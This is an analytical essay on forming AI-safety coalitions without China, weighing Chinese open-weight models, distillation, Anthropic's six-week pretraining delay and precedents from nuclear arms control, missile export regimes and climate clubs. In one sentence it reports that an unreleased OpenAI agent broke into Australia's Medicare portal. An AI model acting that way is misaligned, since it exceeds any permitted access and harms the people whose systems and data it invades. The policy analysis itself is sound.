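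Some US companies use Chinese models extensively. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

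But the committee does not blame safety rules for any of this. It found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* opposed the inquiry but agreed that the models were cheap. In its article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

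Safety could still indirectly affect which developer a customer chooses. A company that wants to run and adapt a model on its own servers needs the weights, and most leading American developers don't publish theirs, for commercial as well as safety reasons. If a club required its members to keep the weights of their best models private, such companies would have even more reason to choose a developer outside it.

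The switch may also benefit the outsider less than the customer. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, since anyone can download the models. Alibaba therefore doesn't gain a sale when an American developer loses one this way. This may change, because the committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. For now, it says, state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, so they probably don't rely on sales lost by American developers to pay for their next models.

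Not every customer who switches to a developer outside the club adds to the danger. A model that summarises complaints about holiday flats is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. Someone planning an attack matters much more, but will not appear in a survey of corporate software.

### Distillation and who depends on whom

Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Citing federal investigations, the committee accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American frontier models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on the answers they took.

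Distillation is a common technique, however, and may be only one of several reasons Chinese models have improved. GLM-5.3 is consistent with that, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Z.ai therefore probably could not have copied it directly, though it may have learned from other American models.

Whether outsiders can displace members who slow down depends partly on how much they copy from them. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, they will catch up with American developers who slow down but have trouble passing them. A slowdown in the United States would then slow China too, after a delay. If Chinese developers can advance on their own, they will continue at the same speed and may overtake. The committee presents its account of Chinese progress as a warning, but if the account is right, the United States could slow down with less risk of being overtaken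 than it seems.

Members could also make distillation harder, for example by closing fraudulent accounts. That would lengthen their lead without asking anyone to build AI faster.

### Researchers and the race to the top

The evidence on talent comes largely from one chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He says the same sometimes happens with customers, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

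If Amodei is right, restraint can attract talent and customers instead of driving them away, and can spread to developers that never signed an agreement. He adds that the effect is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, although being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom.

His account is plausible for American companies, which recruit from the same pool and sell to the same customers. It applies much less obviously to DeepSeek, whose recruits are unlikely to be choosing between it and Anthropic. It also leaves out people who went elsewhere because they wanted fewer rules, since it describes only those who chose Anthropic. A count of researchers moving in both directions would be better evidence.

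### Rules that members may loosen

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to loosen their requirements. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

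Google was less specific in its framework of February 2025, writing that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer reached the same dangerous capability, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its promise to hold back training until adequate safeguards were ready, partly because it saw little use in stopping alone while competitors carried on. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed again.

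How much risk one more careless developer adds depends on the danger. Once anybody can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second model with weak safeguards adds less risk. For loss of control, however, an outsider's carelessness gives a member almost no excuse to give up its own restraint. In the five-developer example, a member that does so adds about 0.95 percentage points to the total risk when the outsider's risk is 2 per cent, and about 0.93 points when it is 4 per cent.

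Still, a company may promise more if it knows these clauses let it change course when a rival undercuts it, and OpenAI's conditions would at least make the change public. But such clauses also tie a member's safety to the conduct of developers the club cannot influence.

Companies also have a reason to keep up if they trust themselves more than their rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that a company puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80 per cent if it develops AI quickly itself, and at 60 per cent if somebody else does. On those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning holds for a single company, but if several companies believe this about themselves, none of them slows down.

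### What a six-week delay is worth

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

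In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay gives everyone else a median of only two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the same project's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

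| Restraint | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
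| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3½–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. To calculate the figures for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these numbers come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

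Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may erase a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google and still give the rest of the world only two or three extra days. A company that delays alone gives up a lot for little extra time, which explains why Amodei wants a law that would make all of the companies wait.

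Anthropic can also lower the risk by using the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. By supporting a rule for everybody, OpenAI gives up much less than it would by matching Anthropic's delay.

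### A coalition with a lead to spend

Displacement is a problem only if outsiders can take over what the members give up. A coalition far enough ahead could slow down and make its systems safer without being overtaken. This is the best case for leaving a rival out, and Amodei has made it more fully than anyone else in the industry. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes the version Amodei published in June 2026. Democracies would coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Governments could block a model if independent testers found it posed an unacceptable risk.

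In Amodei's plan, limits on chips hold the rival back and give the coalition time, while common rules stop the coalition's own companies from using that time to race one another. The coalition can also use its more advanced AI to defend against systems that others build carelessly. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a complete halt would let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first. His plan also includes talks with Beijing on AI safety alongside the export controls.

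Belfield goes further and proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies that would bring the largest training runs together at a few well-guarded sites. Chips make this more practical because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. The last stage of Belfield's proposal is a set of agreements with adversaries, so the coalition would start closed but could open later.

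The weakest premise is the size of the lead. If the coalition is seven months ahead and works at half speed while China carries on as before, the two are level after 14 months. By then the coalition has done seven months' worth of development, so it has gained seven extra months for safety, the same as its original lead. Amodei hoped in an earlier essay that pacing might buy "an extra year or two". The longest gap in Epoch AI's data, 14 months, would barely cover one year, and he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

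Chip controls could lengthen the lead, and if China depended on distillation, it would slow down along with the coalition. But Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mostly on computing power, and accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Theft could also end the lead suddenly. RAND, an American research organisation, has set out five levels of security, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, but it would need a higher level to stop a foreign intelligence service.

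The lead a coalition needs depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China, so some agreement with Beijing is probably necessary. Amodei is more hopeful about what companies can do in the time they have. If a few months of work on security and testing would remove most of the danger, a coalition could do that work before others caught up, but it could not if researchers needed a decade.

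Competition inside the coalition is easier to deal with, at least in principle. American companies share any lead over China, but none of them can use it to slow down alone without falling behind the others. Congress could solve this by imposing binding rules on all of them, and Belfield's joint project would solve it by reducing the number of companies racing. Without either, a careful American company's closest rival is still another American company, even if China is excluded.

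The premise about the rival's reaction is the hardest to test. The committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds support the companies building it. Beijing would have these ambitions whether or not Anthropic postponed a training run, so there is little sign that American restraint has made Chinese developers speed up. There is also little sign that it has slowed them down. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and DeepSeek has a new risk policy. Both steps show some caution, but the companies may have taken them for other reasons.

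A coalition that restricts chips gives China more reason for distrust than a voluntary delay would. Ryan objects that a closed group lacks legitimacy with the countries it leaves out and cannot verify what happens inside them, although the harm from an accident or an engineered disease would cross its borders. Lifland would rather have the United States pause research first, partly to show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This fallback closely resembles Amodei's coalition, but Lifland would use it only after trying to include China.

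## Arms control agreements that left out a major power

Since the early nuclear age, governments have had to choose between starting without a rival and waiting for it to join. Four arms control agreements went ahead without at least one important power: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Missile Technology Control Regime, both from 1987. In February 2026, by contrast, the United States let the last limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expire, partly because it wanted China in the next treaty.

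### The test ban and the countries that kept testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. In July 1963 they negotiated a narrower agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in under two weeks. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Governments could detect an atmospheric explosion from abroad, so no country had to admit inspectors.

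More than 100 states joined, but France and China refused. France had exploded its first bomb only in 1960 and still wanted a hydrogen bomb. President Kennedy suggested that the United States might give France technical help if it signed, but Charles de Gaulle turned him down. China had not yet tested a bomb and denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly.

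China then exploded 22 devices in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, and France exploded 46 over the Pacific between 1966 and 1974, including five small safety trials. The totals in the table come from the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| | 1945–1963 | 1964–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests | About 475 | 68 |
| Total yield | About 409 megatons | About 31 megatons |
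| Average yield per year | About 23 megatons | About 2 megatons |

The comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, because the Americans and Soviets had set off many of their largest bombs in 1961 and 1962 and might have tested less in the air afterwards anyway. Still, a complete halt by France and China in 1963 would have prevented only about 7 per cent of the yield for the whole period. Fallout follows the total-effort rule, since every explosion adds to it, and the three members had caused nearly all of it.

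The average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation. By 2000 it had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts. Doses were much higher near the test sites, including those in Polynesia and Xinjiang.

The treaty did far less to limit the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded well over 1,000 more devices underground after 1963, so their arms race continued even though they had given up other kinds of testing. China tested its first hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The treaty failed as a way to stop new nuclear powers, but it would be hard to argue that its three members should have kept polluting the air until China was ready to stop.

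### The INF Treaty and China's missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, neither had much reason to involve China, because their dispute was about Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of Western Europe, and the United States had responded by deploying its own missiles there.

The INF Treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2019). China gained without giving up anything, because the ban also covered the missiles the Soviet Union had kept east of the Urals. These made up about a third of the Soviet missiles in this class and included 162 SS-20s to threaten China.

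China went on to build a large force of the same kind. The Washington Times (2026) reports US Defense Intelligence Agency figures of 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, for a total of 1,850, almost exactly as many as the Soviet Union destroyed. Many of the Chinese missiles carry conventional warheads, so the forces aren't equivalent, but the treaty would have banned a member from having nearly all of them.

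The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, and people still disagree about whether Russia or China was the reason. The argument that it was Russia rests largely on the sequence of events. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes years of American complaints about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. US intelligence concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing the missile, probably by the mid-2000s, and had tested it in a way meant to disguise its range. Russia deployed the missile around December 2016 but denied that it violated the treaty.

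In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and China could have done nothing to meet that demand. In a fact sheet on the withdrawal, the White House also focused on the Russian missile, and added that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges.

But the violation doesn't fully explain why the United States left. The defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, and in December of that year the administration still planned to press Russia back into compliance. Woolf reports that critics warned withdrawal would free Russia to deploy more.

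Leaving the treaty made more sense to people worried about China. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told senators in 2017 that the limits hindered efforts to keep up with China. John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, had argued for withdrawal in 2014, partly for the same reason. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says the Trump administration cited China as a major reason for leaving. Russia's violation probably determined when the United States left and on what legal grounds, while China's missiles made leaving more attractive than trying to repair the treaty.

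American officers disagreed about how much the limits mattered. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the United States didn't need new land-based missiles because its planes and ships could already hit the same targets in China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Counterproductive Decision to “Terminate” the INF Treaty*.

China's absence also gave Russia a reason to want to leave the treaty. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed, with American support, opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but none joined. The Arms Control Association says that neither government put serious effort into the proposal. Russia also complained about NATO's expansion and missile defences, so China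 was at most one of several motives.

The treaty had another weakness, which including China would not have fixed. It allowed inspections for only 13 years, until 2001, and Russia seems to have started work on the 9M729 missile soon afterwards.

The treaty kept land-based missiles of these ranges out of Europe for about 25 years, despite China's absence. The United States tested a land-based cruise missile within weeks of the treaty's end, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

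### What holding out for China cost

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year. President Trump first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

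Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on the eve of New START's expiry that true arms control was now "impossible" without China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, called this a repeat of Trump's failed attempt to include China in 2020. That year, the American negotiator put Chinese flags in front of empty seats at talks with Russia in Vienna. China, which did not attend, called the display "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing", according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?* (2026).

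A three-way treaty is difficult partly because the arsenals are so different. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, gives these figures, which leave out retired weapons:

| State | Nuclear warheads | Share of the five arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,300 | 47% |
| United States | 3,700 | 41% |
| China | 600 | 7% |
| Britain and France together | 500 | 5% |

A new deal between Washington and Moscow alone would therefore cover 88 per cent of these weapons. Past treaties between the two generally set equal limits. If China demanded equality too, the United States would have to let Russia and China each have as many warheads as it had, or cut its own arsenal enormously. If everyone froze at current levels, China would be held to about a sixth of the American total. China has long said that the other two must cut first, and Russia responds to calls to include China by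 insisting that Britain and France be included too.

American officials had reason to worry about China, which had 250 warheads in 2015 and which the Pentagon expects to have 1,000 by 2030. A bilateral treaty that made sense in 2010 might be a bad deal for a country that has to deter two large rivals at once. Another sticking point was that Washington wanted to limit Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START didn't cover.

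The United States gave up less by refusing Putin's offer than it would have by leaving a working treaty. Inspections had stopped in 2020, Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and Putin did not offer to bring verification back. A week after New START expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argued that the treaty's end need not start an arms race or cause a massive American build-up. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if the United States began a race, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster.

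The talks that were supposed to replace the limits did not take place. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published in Russia six months after the expiry, cites a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps towards arms limits. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*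 (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Even the dialogue may add little. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that China, Russia and the United States have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without producing any limits. The most encouraging sign was that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds much like that condition.

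So far, the United States has given up an informal cap without inspections in return for a promise to talk. That is a modest loss, and insisting on China's inclusion could still prove worthwhile if the talks lead to limits on all three countries. But the United States could have accepted Putin's one-year offer in September 2025 and kept pressing China in the meantime.

### Missile sales and armed drones

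The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of exporters that agree not to sell certain missiles and parts. The G7 countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Under its strictest rule, members should almost never export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what a country would need to deliver a simple nuclear bomb.

An agreement among sellers has a weakness that the test ban did not. If a member refuses to sell a weapon, the buyer can get it from an outsider.

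North Korea copied the Scud, an old Soviet missile, and sold versions of it to Iran, Syria and others. Its larger Nodong missile became the basis for Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3. The analyst Joshua Pollack estimated that North Korea supplied about 40 per cent of the roughly 1,200 complete ballistic missiles exported to developing countries between 1987 and 2009. Most of these sales came early in that period, and the trade shrank in the 1990s as customers learned to build their own missiles and the United States pressed them to stop buying.

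The members had more success with technology that North Korea could not provide. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq planned an advanced solid-fuel missile, the Condor II, which relied on parts and engineers from Western Europe. The project ended in the early 1990s under American pressure and tighter export controls, and Argentina later joined the regime.

China is the more important outsider for drones. It promised in the 1990s to respect the main limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime and applied to join in 2004, but members turned it down because of Chinese companies' record of missile exports. The regime treats large drones like missiles, and for years the United States interpreted the rules strictly and sold armed drones to very few allies, while China sold them widely.

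According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that after China entered the export market, around 2011, autocracies became more likely than democracies to get armed drones. It counted 18 countries that acquired them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China.

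The United States eventually loosened its own rules, after officials and manufacturers had argued for years that American restraint was causing it to lose the market to China. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would apply a less restrictive category to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which include the main American models. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to review sales of large drones as if they were fighter aircraft.

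The regime's membership explains only part of what looks like displacement followed by members relaxing their rules. The CH-4, one of China's most popular armed drones, carries about 345 kilograms, which is below the strict limit, so China could probably have sold it even as a member. Turkey has been a member since 1997 and has sold its even lighter TB2 to more than 30 countries. American exporters lost sales partly because, for many of the drones buyers wanted, their government's policy was tougher than the regime required.

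Admitting China in 2004 might have restrained sales of larger drones and of missile parts. It would also have given China a veto over changes to the rules, since members decide by consensus. It is hard to say whether the restraint would have been worth the veto.

### Bringing France into the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven exporters of nuclear technology met in London to agree on common rules for sales. The main difficulty was France, a leading exporter that had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

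An earlier committee of exporters was tied to the NPT, so France stayed out. The others therefore set up the new group without a formal link to the treaty, and France joined the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany in London.

Including France led to weaker rules. Several members wanted to sell only to countries that accepted inspections of *all* their nuclear facilities, but France and West Germany resisted. The guidelines published in 1978 required inspections only for the exported items, along with restraint in selling the most sensitive equipment. In return, the group gained some influence over France, the exporter most likely to undercut it. Within about three years of the first meeting, two French deals to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan had collapsed, largely because of American pressure.

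The exporters adopted the stricter rule on inspections in 1992, the year France joined the NPT. They had included France from the start, despite its reluctance, and tightened the rules 17 years later, which is the reverse of the order that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. This approach probably worked because a group without France would have had stricter rules on paper but lost contracts to French companies.

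China did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004. In the early 1980s, according to American officials, it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the machines that enrich uranium. In 1996, eight years before it joined the group, China promised the United States not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international inspections. Direct bargaining therefore seems to have changed China's conduct more than membership did.

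Even as a member, China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept inspections of all its facilities. China told the other members that an older agreement covered these projects. Several doubted this, but the guidelines are voluntary, so nobody could stop the work. The reactors are under inspection, which makes them much less useful for making bombs than the magnets were.

In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its rules to allow civilian nuclear trade with India. India had never signed the NPT, and the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. India promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to continue its moratorium on testing.

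Supporters said this brought an important outsider partly into line. Critics replied that India could now import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. SIPRI estimates that India's arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's grew by a similar amount without any exception, so the exception may have had little to do with India's growth. A more certain harm is that China has been able to point to India when other members objected to its sales to Pakistan. India has wanted full membership since at least 2016, but China is among the members blocking it.

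### When starting without a rival worked

The outsider's power does little to explain the difference between these cases. China was much stronger than North Korea in the 1980s, yet its absence did little harm to the INF Treaty for two decades, while North Korea undermined the Missile Technology Control Regime from the start.

| Agreement | Main outsiders | How much of the danger members controlled | Could outsiders undo the members' restraint? |
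|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | France, China | About 99% of the yield exploded before 1964 | No, only add fallout of their own |
| INF Treaty | China | Nearly all such missiles in Europe | Not in Europe; increasingly in Asia |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | North Korea, China | Most advanced technology, but not Scuds | Yes, by selling to the same customers |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | China until 2004 | Most exports, once France had joined | Partly, as Pakistan's programme showed |

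Partial membership worked best when members caused most of the harm. The less French and Chinese tests added to the total, the less it mattered that they continued. Members of an export club cause only part of the harm directly, so the club's success depends on whether customers can get the goods elsewhere. That is why the exporters needed France in 1975, and why the missile regime could stop the Condor II but not the Scud.

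Agreements also worked better when members benefited even if the outsider never changed. Western Europe was safer without SS-20s whatever China did. Members of the test ban could still test underground, so no outsider could gain much of a military advantage from their restraint. A more ambitious ban might have collapsed once China began testing. The INF Treaty was stricter because its members had to give up a whole class of weapon, and the gap between them and China became harder to tolerate as China's missile force grew.

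Four agreements are too few to establish these conditions as general rules, and relations between Washington and Moscow affected all four. The INF Treaty might have survived China's build-up if Russia had complied with it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is that AI models are much easier to copy than missiles. North Korea had to build each Scud it sold, and a navy could stop the ship carrying it. Every downloaded copy of an open-weight model works as well as the original, so an outsider that releases one capable model can undo members' restraint on a scale North Korea never could. Members also can't get rid of a released model the way the Soviet Union and the United States got rid of 2,692 missiles.

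Advanced chips resemble nuclear equipment more closely than AI models do, because they are physical goods that few companies can make. A club that controlled chips might resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, like it, need to include every major seller. A club that asked its members to withhold models would be closer to the Missile Technology Control Regime, though the outsider would be more capable.

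Progress in AI is also harder to measure than weapons. New START limited the numbers of warheads, missiles and bombers, which inspectors could check. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI capability, which is one reason DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far DeepSeek trailed the American frontier. Under a treaty that limited capability, such disagreements would become accusations of cheating.

The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban avoided a similar problem by banning only the tests that everyone could detect. An AI agreement could likewise regulate the release of models, which is public, and leave out training and use inside companies. But testing went underground after 1963, and AI developers might also keep their most dangerous systems in-house. Underground tests did little harm to people abroad, but unreleased AI systems can do such harm, as when an agent that OpenAI had not released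 broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Inspecting such systems would be harder than counting missiles, because the transparency that reassures a rival can also reveal what the rival wants to learn.

Private companies also lead AI development. In 1963 three governments owned every bomb the treaty affected, so their promises were enough. A government that promises restraint in AI must also get its companies to comply, and they have customers and investors to consider. Armed drones are the nearest precedent. American manufacturers complained of losing sales to Chinese competitors, and their government relaxed its export rules, even though the sales at stake were tiny compared with the revenue of the largest AI companies. One advantage of private development is that a company can accept a commitment its government rejects, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Paris.

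How quickly the excluded power becomes a concern may matter more than any of this. The United States and Russia had about two decades before China's missiles became a serious argument against the INF Treaty. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so an AI club could face the same argument soon after its members start to limit their own development.

These differences matter more for some AI dangers than for others. The risks of losing control of a system add up across developers, much as fallout from nuclear tests added up across countries. Help with cyberattacks is more like the missile trade, because an attacker whom OpenAI and Anthropic turn away can download GLM-5.3, just as Iran could buy Scuds from North Korea.

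## Climate clubs and the cost of staying outside

Kennedy offered de Gaulle technical help in return for signing the test ban, and France faced few consequences for refusing. Climate economists have worked out what might happen if countries that stayed outside an agreement faced greater penalties. Their best-known proposal is a club whose members put a tariff on everything they import from non-members. No government has set one up, but two weaker versions exist, and several proposals would apply the same idea to AI.

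### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with a country acting alone. It pays the full cost of cutting its emissions, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and the country suffers a tenth of that, it gains only from cuts that cost less than $2.50 a tonne. In a world of ten equal countries, the carbon price would therefore be a tenth of the efficient level. Nordhaus puts it at about 12 per cent of that level in the real world, where economies are unequal.

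Countries that act together consider the damage their emissions do to one another, so they cut more. But each new member raises the cuts required of every member, which makes leaving more tempting. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. A country on its own cuts 1 unit. In a coalition of *m* countries, each cuts *m* units and has a net gain of *m*²/2. If one leaves, the others reduce their cuts to *m* − 1 units each, while the country that left cuts 1 unit and has a net gain of (*m* − 1)² + ½.

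| Size of coalition | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

So no coalition of four or more identical countries lasts, however many countries there are. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level. A larger agreement can survive only if its members have to do very little. When Nordhaus put the original members of the Kyoto Protocol into a more realistic model with 15 regions and no penalties, the coalition broke up in every run.

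### How a tariff changes the choice

Suppose that joining a club costs a country 10 and returns 2 to it in reduced damage, for a net loss of 8. The country is better off joining only if the club's penalty on outsiders exceeds that net loss, so a penalty of 9 would be enough but a penalty of 5 would not. The country's calculation doesn't include the benefit to the rest of the world.

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members. The tariff is a way to make countries join, and it doesn't have to match the carbon emitted in making any particular product. A duty based on that carbon would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

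Nordhaus illustrates the choice with the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 4 per cent tariff and a club that all the other rich countries have joined.

| Effect on the United States ($ billion a year) | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
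| Effect of the tariff on its trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

The tariff changes the effect of joining the club on the United States from a loss of $8.2 billion to a gain of $44.1 billion. About 70 per cent of that change comes from what the United States would gain by taxing the remaining outsiders, and the other 30 per cent from the tariffs it would avoid. The gain from taxing outsiders shrinks as the club grows, because fewer of them remain.

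Nordhaus then tried four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What it took to get regions to join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of 2–3% brought in every region |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of 2–3% brought in every region |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gain; at 2%, only about three regions joined |
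| $100 | 72% | Some regions stayed out even at 10% |

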